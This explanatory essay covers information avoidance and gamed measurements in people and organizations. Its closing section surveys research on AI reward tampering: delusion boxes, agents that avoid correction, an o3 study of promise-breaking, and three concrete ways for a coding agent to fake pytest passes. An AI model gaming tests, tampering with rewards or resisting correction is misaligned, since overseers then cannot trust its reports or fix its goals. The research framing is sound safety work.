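People also avoid information when they have no selfish choice to excuse. Huntington's disease is a fatal inherited brain disorder that usually appears in middle age. The child of an affected parent has a 50 percent chance of carrying the gene, and a test can show with near certainty whether they do. Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey reported in 2013 that few people at risk took the test before they had symptoms, although it cost them little. Untested people were optimistic about their health and made decisions, such as when to retire, as if they didn't have the disease. People who knew they had it behaved quite differently.

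Fear of bad news explains why people would skip the test, but not why they would then plan as if they were healthy. Someone who hasn't taken it still has the risk she started with, so her plans should fall between those of a carrier and those of a person without the gene. Oster and colleagues therefore used Brunnermeier and Parker's model of optimism, in which an untested person can believe she is probably fine. A positive result would take that belief away, and better planning may not make up for the loss.

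Investors avoid smaller pieces of bad news. Niklas Karlsson, George Loewenstein and Duane Seppi found in 2009 that people looked up their portfolios less often after the market had fallen. In a later study of US retirement accounts, Loewenstein, Seppi and two colleagues found that logins dropped by 9.5 percent after market declines. Most of these investors had probably heard that the market was down, so all they avoided learning was exactly how much they had lost. The drop in logins doesn't by itself prove that they were protecting their feelings, because people who think of trading mainly when prices rise would also log in less after a fall.

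David Eil and Justin Rao's experiment, which Bénabou and Henkel describe, is cleaner because participants had no trades to make. They took an IQ test and received several hints about how they ranked in a group. Those who came to believe they ranked near the top would pay to learn their exact rank, while those who believed they were near the bottom had to be paid to learn it.

When bad news arrives anyway, people can still examine it more closely than good news. Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) gave students a saliva test for an enzyme deficiency that supposedly led to pancreatic disease. The test strip was ordinary paper and never changed color. This was bad news for students who had been told that a color change meant they were healthy, and good news for those told that it meant they had the deficiency. The students with bad news took longer to accept the result, more of them retested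 themselves, and they considered the test less accurate.

The extra time and the repeated tests are a form of selective stopping, like the longer searches that Chen and Heese observed when early signs were unwelcome. But a sign of disease is reasonably surprising to a healthy student, and surprise is a good reason to check a result again. To show bias, researchers need to compare welcome and unwelcome results that are equally surprising. Eil and Rao came closer to this when they found that participants updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires after good news about their IQ rank but responded too little to bad news. The difference disappeared when the ranking came from a meaningless card task.

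### When not knowing is reasonable

Testing for an untreatable disease such as Huntington's may cause distress, but the result can help people at risk make decisions about children, work and savings. Someone who declines the test could still save as a person with a 50 percent risk should, and so avoid the distress without much harm to her plans. If she instead saves as if she were certain to be healthy, she may have too little money if she becomes ill.

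An investor who knows he sells in a panic may also benefit from avoiding information, as Carrillo and Mariotti's smoker did. An examiner who covers the names on exam papers avoids information that could bias her. She would cover them whether or not she expected to like what she saw, whereas the investors in these studies looked less only after bad news. In versions of the dictator game, some participants avoid learning their own payoff so that it can't tempt them, though Grossman and Hua call such cases rare and fragile.

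Avoiding information is harder to defend when it harms someone else. In the dictator game, a dictator who doesn't look at the stranger's payoffs keeps an average of 50 cents more than one who looks and acts fairly, while the stranger gets an average of $2 less.

### Getting people to look

The most reliable remedy is to provide the information without waiting for people to ask, which in Vu and colleagues' data would raise altruistic choices from 39 to 55 percent. If people must ask for it, a small change in price can matter, because many evidently value not knowing at less than 10 cents. Marta Serra-Garcia and Nora Szech offered people an envelope that held either a $10 donation to charity or nothing. Those who left it closed could take about $2.50 for themselves without knowing whether a charity had lost $10. Slightly less than half left it closed when opening it was free, compared with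 about 30 percent when leaving it closed cost them 10 cents and about 70 percent when opening it cost 10 cents.

Researchers disagree about moral appeals. Grossman and van der Weele recommend them, along with codes of conduct, to make people care more about their self-image. Vu and Leib recommend less moral emphasis, because a threat to self-image gives people a reason to avoid information. Vu has also written that this advice needs more systematic testing. The evidence so far doesn't settle the matter. Grossman and Hua report that some moral and institutional framing affects avoidance, but that labeling the selfish choice as corruption or prompting people to feel empathy does not.

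## How organizations make their own measurements reassuring

An organization produces its own measurements, so its staff can choose what to count, when to count it and who checks the result. This gives them more ways to avoid a fact than a participant in a laboratory dictator game, who does it by not pressing a button. They also have more at stake than the participant's dollar, because a bad figure can get a manager fired or force a county to impose expensive controls on its factories.

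### Why a measure loses value once it decides rewards

The economist Charles Goodhart studied British attempts to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. Money and inflation had moved together in the past, but the link weakened when the government tried to set policy by it. Goodhart's law is the general claim that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it". *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) attributes this to people changing their behavior when they know their data will be used to control them.

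Campbell's law, proposed by the psychologist Donald Campbell in the 1970s, holds that the more a social statistic counts in decisions, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it describes. Test scores may be a fair sign of what pupils know until a school's funding depends on them. Then teachers drill for the test, scores rise, and pupils learn less of what the test leaves out.

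Suppose that 100 hospitals give good care and 100 give poor care. At first, 90 of the good ones and 10 of the poor ones meet a target for waiting times, so a hospital that reports success is 90 percent likely to be good. Then the government starts dismissing managers who miss the target, and half of the hospitals that miss it adjust their records to show success. Now 150 hospitals report success, of which 95 are good, so that likelihood falls to 63 percent. Reported success has risen by half although no patient waits any less, and the government sees the same total as it would if 50 hospitals had really shortened their waits.

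Targets can do damage even when every figure is accurate. In a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, people divide their effort among several tasks and move it toward the ones that earn rewards. Bevan and Hood take the model to show that neither a few good measures nor many poor ones can prevent serious distortion. Soviet planners created a further problem by basing each year's target on the previous year's output. The economist Alec Nove observed that a wise factory director would therefore beat the plan by 5 percent but never by 25.

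### Ambulances that arrived in under eight minutes

In 2001 the English Department of Health began publishing star ratings for National Health Service (NHS) trusts, the local organizations that run hospitals and ambulances. A trust with no stars faced public shaming, and its managers risked dismissal. Ambulance trusts had to reach 75 percent of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes. This target dated from 1996, but in 1999–2000 some trusts were reaching only 40 percent in time. By the end of 2002–03, the first year the target counted toward the stars, even the worst trust reported nearly 70 percent.

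Some of the improvement in ambulance response times existed only in the records. In 2003 the Commission for Health Improvement, an inspectorate, found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to less than eight minutes. Bevan and Hood compare one trust's records, in which the number of responses declined fairly smoothly as the times got longer, with another's, in which it spiked at eight minutes and then dropped. The second pattern strongly suggests that staff had changed times of between eight and nine minutes to less than eight. But these changes alone could raise the share of calls a trust met within eight minutes from 40 to 70 percent only if 30 percent of its calls had taken between eight and nine minutes, so the trusts must have changed other things too.

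Ambulance trusts had several ways to improve their recorded response times. Trusts classed anywhere from less than 10 percent to more than 50 percent of emergency calls as life-threatening, and the rules were unclear about when the clock started. Critics alleged that some trusts had moved depots from the countryside to towns, where more calls came from nearby. The clock also stopped when the first vehicle arrived. According to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, that vehicle could be a motorbike, and one in four patients who needed a hospital had a further, hidden wait for a vehicle that could take them there. A paramedic on a motorbike can save a life, so sending one isn't purely evidence management, but it comes much closer when the patient plainly needs a stretcher and the aim is to stop the clock.

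Hospitals responded to their targets in similar ways. Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours, and the share who stayed longer fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent in the spring of 2004. The National Audit Office found that patients were more satisfied as a result. But in 2004–05 trusts reported meeting the limit for 96 percent of patients, while only 77 percent of patients surveyed said it had been met. Some hospitals kept people waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of admission. Others brought in extra staff for the period when performance was measured. Patients in that period did get faster care, but the figures were poor evidence about the rest of the year.

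The worst harm Bevan and Hood report came from an eye clinic that met its target for new patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result.

There are also signs of real progress. In March 2003, almost nobody in England had reportedly waited more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10 percent of waiting patients in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings. Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the improvement was genuine, because nobody systematically audited the data. Bevan's later work is more favorable. According to a summary by his university, LSE, targets with sanctions can improve performance when they measure something important that is hard to manipulate, such as ambulance response times. Given what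 inspectors found in a third of the trusts, auditors would still need to check how those times are recorded.

### Auditors who need repeat business

An outside auditor is the usual remedy for doubtful figures, but it matters who hires the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator to see what would happen if this changed. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a reformed system:

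| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays, and how much | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Checks on the auditor | Little oversight | Engineers repeat 20% of readings without warning |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |
| False reports that a reading met the standard | 29% | About 6% |

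Under the usual system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, while true emissions were typically higher. The researchers found this by sending engineers to measure the same pollutants in the same places soon after the auditors' visits. They estimated that an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. Audits sold for an average of 24,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

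Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more truthfully on plants that hadn't chosen it than on plants that had. So the false reports under the usual system can't have come only from an unusually dishonest group of auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the reformed system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for them. This is the strongest evidence in the literature on organizations that better measurement can improve the conditions being measured, because the plants that got honest auditors were chosen at random.

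The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A well-paid auditor whom nobody checks can still take a bribe, and an auditor who faces checks but depends on the plant for next year's contract still benefits from being known as lenient. Under both the old system and the reformed one, plants also knew when the auditor was coming, so they could run their filters harder that day.

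### Monitors that miss the bad days

An agency can make its record look better without falsifying anything by skipping readings that it expects to be bad. US states measure their own air quality to show that they comply with the federal Clean Air Act, and a county that fails the standards must impose costly controls on its factories. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) typically lets each monitor miss up to 25 percent of its required readings in a quarter. It ignores the missing days, which in effect assumes that the air on those days was no different. Many of the agencies that run the monitors also forecast pollution, so they can predict which days are likely to produce bad readings.

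*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) begins with an air monitor on the roof of a firehouse in Jersey City. In September 2013 officials closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, causing huge traffic jams. The monitor recorded nothing for 13 days around that time, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA blamed a malfunction, and the outage began three days before the lanes closed, so the timing may be a coincidence. But from 2007 to 2014 the monitor collected about 88 percent of its readings overall, and about a third fewer on the 21 days when the city had warned residents of bad air.

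The researchers then examined 1,359 monitors across the country. Some would fail on alert days by chance, so they compared each monitor's record with what random dates would have produced. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. A monitor in a county that had failed the federal standards was 64 percent more likely to be suspicious than one elsewhere in the same state. One would expect this if agencies were trying to avoid penalties, but not if the equipment were simply faulty.

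Mu and colleagues used nearby monitors to estimate the pollution on some of the missing days. They estimated that fine particles at the suspicious monitors exceeded 15 micrograms per cubic meter, then the limit for the long-run average, on 23 percent of those days, and exceeded the daily limit of 35 on 2.7 percent.

EPA officials offered the researchers an innocent explanation: agencies may take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare them for the pollution. Mu and colleagues reply that this maintenance would have made the monitors miss the peaks they were supposed to record. That makes the practice bad for the data but doesn't prove a bad motive, though an agency that wanted to record the peaks could have serviced its monitors on a day when the forecast was clean. The officials agreed that the agencies under suspicion should be told that their data look different from other agencies'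 data.

Some air pollution monitors take readings only every sixth day, on dates that the EPA publishes a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used 13 years of satellite observations to compare monitored and unmonitored days near these sites. Particle pollution was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days. The gap was more than 7 percent when a county had recently come close to the legal limit, and almost zero when its air had been good. The satellite data are rough, because the satellite passes only once a day and measures the whole column of air. But neither the weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle, and there was no gap after a monitor was retired or at sites with daily monitoring.

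The readings are accurate, and the air really is cleaner on the day of the measurement. The EPA is misled because it assumes the other five days are similar. Zou also found that cities were 10 percent more likely to issue a public air-quality warning, which asks residents to drive less, on a day when a monitor was running. This suggests that local governments, as well as factories, respond to the monitoring schedule, since the timing of warnings meant only to protect people's health wouldn't depend on it.

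Polluters can exploit monitoring gaps that depend on place or weather, as well as time. *Under the Spotlight* cites a 2024 finding by Yang and colleagues that Chinese local governments concentrated their clean-up around monitoring stations. VoxChina's *Pollution in the Rain* describes Chinese firms that release waste in wet weather because the rules on water quality assume dry conditions.

### Evidence that nobody set out to manage

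In 2001 the National Audit Office reported that nine NHS trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some managers appear to have falsified figures. Elsewhere, junior staff had followed an incorrect established procedure, presumably without meaning to mislead anyone. But if the procedure had made the lists look longer instead of shorter, a manager would probably have noticed and corrected it.

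An organization can manage its evidence in this way without any member intending it. Managers question procedures that make the figures worse and leave alone the ones that make them better, so a procedure may last only because of its effect on the figures. Career incentives can have the same effect. Bevan and Hood compare this to Gresham's law, by which bad money drives out good, because managers who report honestly look worse than those who don't and learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage.

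Delegation makes it easier for an organization to produce reassuring figures. A minister sets a target, a chief executive demands that her staff meet it, and someone three levels down finds a way to make the figures meet it. Each can truthfully describe their own part. Supervisors may not look closely if the same figures make them look good. In the Soviet Union, the officials who oversaw factories depended on the same indicators as the factory directors, so they tolerated gaming and sometimes encouraged it. Bevan and Hood suggest that a suspicious reader could interpret the lack of audits in England similarly, and call this "Nelson's eye", after the admiral who held a telescope to his blind eye.

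Reports also become milder as they move up an organization. Suppose a hospital's wards produce 50 pieces of good news and 50 of bad news. Four levels of managers each pass on all of the good news and 70 percent of the bad, leaving out problems that they expect to solve themselves. The board hears all 50 pieces of good news but only 12 of the bad (0.7⁴, or 24 percent). No manager has hidden much, yet the share of bad news has fallen from 50 percent to 19. A board that knows about this habit can correct its general impression, like the reader who knows the laboratory's rule for filing test results, but it still won't know what the 38 missing problems are.

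An organization can miss a fact because each of its members knows only part of it. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* describes a customer of the Bank of New England who split large cash withdrawals into amounts just under $10,000, the level at which banks must notify the government. No single teller knew the total, and the bank reported nothing. Prosecutors charged the bank, and in 1987 a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add together what its employees knew. The customer had arranged the tellers' ignorance, so it wasn't evidence management by the bank. A bank would be practicing evidence management if it noticed such gaps and kept them because they were convenient. The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the general problem that an organization's divisions, procedures and dealings with regulators can keep its members from understanding what is going on,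 whether or not anyone wants that.

*Culture and behaviour in the English National Health Service* (Dixon-Woods, Baker, Charles and colleagues, 2014) used interviews, surveys, direct observation of hospitals, board minutes and public data to study how health leaders deal with such gaps. The study distinguished comfort-seeking from problem-sensing, and *Organisational culture* (Dixon-Woods and Martin, 2023) defines both more fully. Comfort-seeking means looking for reassurance, placing too much confidence in the data at hand, and being unable or unwilling to look for information that might reveal problems. Problem-sensing means actively searching for weaknesses in quality and safety, usually with several methods and sources. Dixon-Woods and Martin treat these as two ends of a spectrum and find both at every level, from individual staff to national regulators.

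St George's in London was one trust near the problem-sensing end. In 2000, after two runs of bad results in heart and lung transplants, it reported its own failures and suspended the program before the government withdrew its status. By contrast, a public inquiry found that leaders at the Mid Staffordshire trust, where serious failures of care went on for years, had preferred statistics and reports to what patients told them.

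Comfort-seeking is broader than evidence management, because it includes people who can't look as well as people who don't want to. One way to tell them apart is to check whether leaders examine good figures as hard as bad ones. A board that lacks the skill to question data will accept both, while one that demands a recount only after bad news is practicing selective stopping. Staff complaints alone can't distinguish the two. In interviews for *NHS healthcare worker experiences of moral injury*, most staff felt that people higher up in their trust gave a false impression of the state of the NHS, but the interviews don't show what those people believed.

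### Fooling a regulator or reassuring oneself

Someone who changes a response time from 8:40 to 7:55 has seen the true time, and an agency that switches off a monitor before a smoggy day has read the forecast. In these cases, as with the six-day pollution cycle and the queues of ambulances, the organization, or at least someone in it, knew or expected the bad news and kept it from an outside assessor. These examples therefore tell us little about self-deception.

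The Gujarat plants are a partial exception, since a plant whose auditor took no readings may not have known how much it polluted. But before the experiment, regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable, and the regulator hardly reviewed them. A false report can therefore serve its purpose even if nobody believes it, as long as it completes the file so that nobody has to act.

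Evidence that organizations reassure themselves is weaker, because researchers rarely find a hidden, accurate record to compare with what leaders believed. It comes mostly from interviews, observation and inquiries held after a disaster, when the warning signs look clearer than they did at the time. The best candidates for self-reassurance are officials who assess other organizations. English ministers celebrated figures that they hadn't arranged to audit. The EPA officials who met Mu and colleagues worried much less about cheating by state and local governments than about cheating by companies, although those governments also face penalties.

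Altering a record to deceive outsiders can also mislead the organization itself. An ambulance trust that alters its recorded times to deceive the government may later hire a manager who plans next year's staffing from the altered record. She would be misled like the official who consults her own false diary, except that someone else wrote the record.

### Ignorance arranged in advance

Organizations also prepare evidence for courts. Pentalpha, an appliance maker in Hong Kong, copied a deep fryer made by the French company SEB. It bought the SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where it had no US patent markings. Pentalpha then asked a lawyer whether its design infringed any patents, but didn't tell him that the design was a copy. He failed to find SEB's patent and wrote a letter clearing Pentalpha's fryer for sale.

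SEB sued, and the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court, as *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). The law required that Pentalpha had known about the infringement. The Court ruled that willful blindness would do instead, and set two conditions for it:

1. The defendant must believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

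Together, the two conditions require more than recklessness or negligence. A reckless person merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and a negligent person should have known of one but didn't. A lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. The justices considered that test too loose because it didn't require any active effort to stay ignorant. They upheld the verdict anyway, because they could think of no reason for keeping the lawyer uninformed except to "manufacture a claim of plausible deniability".

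Justice Kennedy dissented. He wrote that a person who thinks a fact highly probable may still conclude that it isn't so, and therefore doesn't know it. He also doubted that willful blindness is always as bad as knowledge. Simons (2022) expects the decision to encourage wider use of the doctrine, which courts have already applied to money laundering, foreign bribery, environmental crime and unpaid child support.

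The two conditions work well for someone who already has a suspicion. In an example from Alexander Sarch's *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), a chief executive suspects that his company's emissions tests are fraudulent. His advisers offer to investigate, but he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters and never to mention the matter again, so his ignorance is no defense.

A more careful executive could act earlier, telling the staff on her first day to settle all compliance problems below her level and keep them out of writing. Suppose that two years later, a factory she has never visited fakes its tests. She didn't suspect that factory, so she doesn't meet the first condition. She also had no need to avoid learning about the fraud when it happened, because her rule already kept such reports from reaching her. Her foresight protects her if a court considers only her state of mind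 during the fraud. A court that considers the day she made the rule has to decide how much she must have foreseen, and about which crimes.

Luban (1999), in *Contrived Ignorance*, describes defense lawyers who use this technique. They rarely ask a client "Did you do it?" Instead, they ask what evidence the police might have, and they interrupt a client who seems too eager to confess. They do this before they know anything, to preserve deniability. Whether this is wrong may depend on what the ignorance is for. Hellman (2009), in *Willfully Blind for Good Reason*, argues that some lawyers and doctors are right to stay ignorant of whether a client or patient is telling the truth. In her view, contrived ignorance is blameworthy only when the decision to remain ignorant isn't justified. On that view, the executive's rule is hard to justify, because it keeps safety problems from the person who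 could fix them.

The sociologist Linsey McGoey calls the broader phenomenon strategic ignorance. (Carrillo and Mariotti used the same phrase for a form of self-control.) In 2012, she argued against the idea that knowledge always brings power and ignorance takes it away. Not knowing can help institutions obtain resources, deny liability after a disaster and keep their standing as experts. Her idea covers the careful executive better than the legal doctrine does, because it doesn't require the executive to suspect anything in particular. In *Wrongs of Ignorance and Ambiguity*, Simon finds the pattern in scandals from Watergate to Enron, where people limited their responsibility by avoiding both knowledge and clear statements. The idea's breadth is also a weakness, because almost any gap in an institution's knowledge is useful to someone, and that alone doesn't prove that anyone kept the gap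 open on purpose.

### Reforms that changed the incentive

In *Deliberate Ignorance and the Law*, Zamir and Yair list three ways the law can discourage ignorance. It can treat people who could have found out as if they had known, require them to find out, or make information harder to overlook. A duty to find out most directly addresses an executive who takes care not to know, because she violates it on her first day.

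The simplest such duty for air pollution is to measure every day. Sites with daily monitoring showed no gap in Zou's data, and daily readings at the roughly 600 sites on the six-day schedule would cost about $12 million more a year. Mu and colleagues suggest filling in missing readings with estimates from nearby monitors, so that a missing reading brings no reward. They could do this for only 39 percent of the missing readings, because the rest had no other monitor close enough.

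Bevan and Hood recommend that hospitals know the general standards but not exactly when or how inspectors will check them, just as drivers may know where a speed camera is but not whether it is switched on. They also recommend independent audits of the data and more in-person visits, because staff often tip off inspectors about problems that are missing from the statistics. The unannounced checks in Gujarat followed the same principle of unpredictability, and they helped reduce air pollution.

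China's experience shows that such reforms can work but can also wear off. Michael Greenstone and colleagues found in 2022 that reported levels of coarse particles rose by 35 percent at once when cities switched to automatic monitors that sent readings straight to the central government. The air hadn't suddenly become dirtier, so officials had evidently been underreporting pollution. The central government later took control of monitoring stations away from local governments and gave it to outside firms that it chose.

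In *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) studied local governments that could no longer choose who measured their air but could still buy other things from the firms that did. A monitoring firm's chance of winning a contract from a government it monitored rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 percent. After such a contract, the area's reported level of fine particles fell by 6 percent, while satellite measurements showed no change. Officials' hopes of promotion, which depends partly on such figures, drove the results.

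*Strategic Capture of Monitors* reports that enforcement near the stations became weaker after the contracts. This is evidence against a local clean-up, which could also have lowered the stations' readings without much effect on the satellite's, but would have required stronger enforcement. The reform had settled who chose the monitors and who paid for the monitoring, as in Gujarat, but it hadn't stopped the local governments from paying the same firms for something else.

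## AI agents that could alter what they measure

A local government that buys services from the firm monitoring its air can get a better air-quality figure without the air getting cleaner. An AI agent may have a similar option if its developers reward it through a sensor, a test or a grader (a person or program that scores its work). Suppose a cleaning robot earns points whenever its camera shows a clean floor. It can clean the floor or tape a photograph of a clean floor over the lens. Both earn the same points because the program awarding them receives only the camera's image.

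### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a device that would make such tricks easy. Everything an agent observes passes through a "delusion box" on its way from the world, and the agent can program the box. At first the box changes nothing, but the agent can make it show anything at all. Ring and Orseau considered four idealized agents with unlimited computing power, which differ in what they try to maximize:

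| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward figure it receives | Sets the figure to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Its chance of soon observing signs that it has reached a goal | Displays those signs |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of what it will observe next | Displays something easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about the world | Mostly leaves it alone, since it learns little from images it wrote itself |

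The reward-seeking agent may not be sure that the box exists. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let r be the average reward it could get without using the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Programming the box to show a reward of 1 gives an expected reward of at least p. Leaving the box alone gives at most pr + (1 − p), which assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. So the agent will start using the box by the time p exceeds 1/(2 − r). This threshold is 67 percent if r is 0.5 and 91 percent if r is 0.9.

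The reward-seeking agent overwrites only its reward and can still receive accurate information about everything else, so it doesn't deceive itself. A robot of this kind would know that the floor was dirty. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, by contrast, have to replace their observations of the world, which blinds them to it. The theorem about average beliefs doesn't limit the reward-seeking agent, because that agent seeks a higher number rather than a more pleasant belief.

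Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's program. For a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box, the only remaining risk is that such a change could end its supply of rewards. Under certain conditions, its best behavior is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive.

### Three paths from an act to a reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze the same problem with diagrams of cause and effect. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, which a program called the reward function calculates. The diagrams have nodes for the agent's act, the state of the world, the observation, the reward function and the reward, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path from one of its acts to a reward.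 There are three such paths:

- **Act → state → observation → reward.** The agent does the task, and the sensor registers the improvement.
- **Act → reward function → reward.** The agent changes how the program calculates the reward.
- **Act → link between state and observation → observation → reward.** The agent changes what the sensor shows for a given state of the world, as the robot does with its photograph.

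The last two are forms of measurement tampering. If a diagram has no path through the reward function, the agent has no incentive to tamper with that function. A path doesn't guarantee an incentive, though, because an arrow means only that one thing can affect another. For example, an agent that already gets the maximum reward in every state gains nothing by tampering.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its designers want diamonds in a goal area. The agent can reach two switches that set how many points each diamond or rock earns, and in another version it can tape small pictures over its camera. Suppose that the switches are at +1 for a diamond and −1 for a rock, that the grid holds one diamond and two rocks, and that the agent has time for one of three plans:

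| Plan | In the goal area at the end | Future reward signal | Present goals, applied to the real area | Present goals, applied to the camera image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the diamond | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Switch rocks to +1 and deliver everything | 1 diamond, 2 rocks | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Tape four pictures of diamonds over the camera | Nothing | 4 | 0 | 4 |

An agent that maximizes its future reward signal will tape over the camera. If it can't reach the camera, it will flip the switch.

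### Judging plans by present goals

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an agent should judge each plan by the reward function it has when it makes the plan. Let Sₜ be the state of the world at a later time t, and let Θₜ (theta) be the settings of the reward function R at that time. An ordinary agent planning at time k maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), while a present-goal agent maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), scoring later states with the settings it had at time k.

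This removes the incentive to flip the switch. The agent can foresee that it would get 3 points, but by its present standards the result is worth −1 because it includes two unwanted rocks. People often reason this way about drugs. Someone may expect to be delighted with a drug after taking it and still refuse it, because the life that follows would be bad by their present values.

However, a present-goal agent may also resist correction. In one version of the grid, the switches start out wrong, so the agent earns points for rocks and loses them for diamonds. Walking past the user corrects the switches. An agent that foresees how this would change its later behavior avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, because a future self that wants diamonds would not serve its present goals.

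Everitt and colleagues can prevent this by making the agent plan as if its present goals will govern everything it does later, even though they won't. The agent then has no reason to avoid the user or touch the switches. It passes the user while working, accepts the correction and collects diamonds. But it also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents, so designers have to decide which matters more. Both designs rely on assumptions that may fail in practice. For example, if other agents can read an agent's goals, it may have reason to change those goals to convince the others that it will cooperate.

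The largest remaining problem is that the agent can control its observations. The right-hand column of the table shows that a present-goal agent still tapes over the camera if it applies its goals to the image. Its goals are still the right ones, but it has falsified the evidence about whether it has met them. The agent may be deterred if it needs the same camera to navigate, but not if the reward function has a separate camera.

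Bill Hibbard proposed calculating the reward from the agent's model of the world instead of from its observations. An agent that remembers taping up the pictures believes that the goal area is empty, so the plan gets no reward. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* says that the proposal depends on an accurate model, though an agent without one would have simpler problems, such as choosing the wrong tool for a task. Everitt and colleagues add that the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and that the agent's observations must at least sometimes reveal whether it has done the task.

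The agent must also judge its plans using its current model. If it instead judged them by what it would believe later, and could change how it forms beliefs, it could score well by making itself believe the goal area was full of diamonds. This is the closest an artificial agent comes to a person who takes a pill to feel that everything is fine.

### Does a trained model want its reward?

These arguments concern agents that maximize reward by definition. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that training with rewards doesn't usually produce such agents. During training, a reward strengthens whatever computations in the network led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. This strengthens habits such as noticing trash and picking it up. Later the robot learns that the button produces the reward. Thinking about the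 button has never led to a reward, so the robot has no particular desire to press it. It may even have a reason not to, since pressing the button would train it to care about the button instead of trash.

Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this need not eventually produce agents that want reward. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people mostly want other things. Training that selects for getting reward also selects for everything that goes with it. If the robot gets a reward only when trash lands in the can, a robot that wants reward has no advantage over one that wants trash in cans.

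The answer is weaker when the reward doesn't match the intended result. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, training favors any pattern of thought that leads to behavior that strengthens the pattern, whether or not it involves a desire for reward. Suppose 5 of 100 programming tasks in training have a faulty test. A model that wants to write correct programs passes 95 of the tests, while a model that habitually satisfies every test, right or wrong, passes all 100. Training therefore favors the habit, if the model ever tries it. Many models seem to finish training without learning certain kinds of cheating only because they never happened to try them.

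By the same reasoning, training can teach a model to tamper with its reward only if the tampering changes the figure that the training program uses. Training will strengthen whatever led the model to raise that figure, but it won't strengthen tampering with a copy in a log file that the program doesn't use. Turner's objection therefore refutes the claim that every trained agent would use a delusion box, but not the claim that training can create habits of altering measures.

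Language models also differ from the robot in that they have read about rewards and graders before their first reward, so training can strengthen thoughts about the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved during its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two versions of each copy on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing the task. The models then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

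A copy of the model from late in training broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier copy, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so training had made the model much more responsive to what it had learned about the grader's preferences. This doesn't show that the model prefers a reward to a finished task, because it broke the promise most often when it had learned that finishing was rewarded. The method also can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that values it as a means to something else.

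### Tests that an agent can't honestly pass

The best evidence on whether AI agents alter their measures comes from programming, where the measure is often a file the agent can edit. A programmer's test runs the code on an example and checks the answer with a line called an assertion. An agent can exploit a faulty test without changing it, by writing code that passes but doesn't do the job, or it can alter the test by changing the assertion, the comparison or the program that reports the result. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) similarly distinguishes fitting code to the visible tests from tampering with whatever decides if an answer is correct.

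An agent can change a test's result without editing the test. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes three ways to get a false pass from pytest, a common program for testing Python code that runs the agent's code and loads its files. The agent's code can quit early with a signal that means success, or return an object that counts as equal to anything it is compared with. The agent can also add a settings file that makes pytest report failures as passes. A stricter evaluator prevents all three by calling the agent's function in a separate process and comparing the answers itself.

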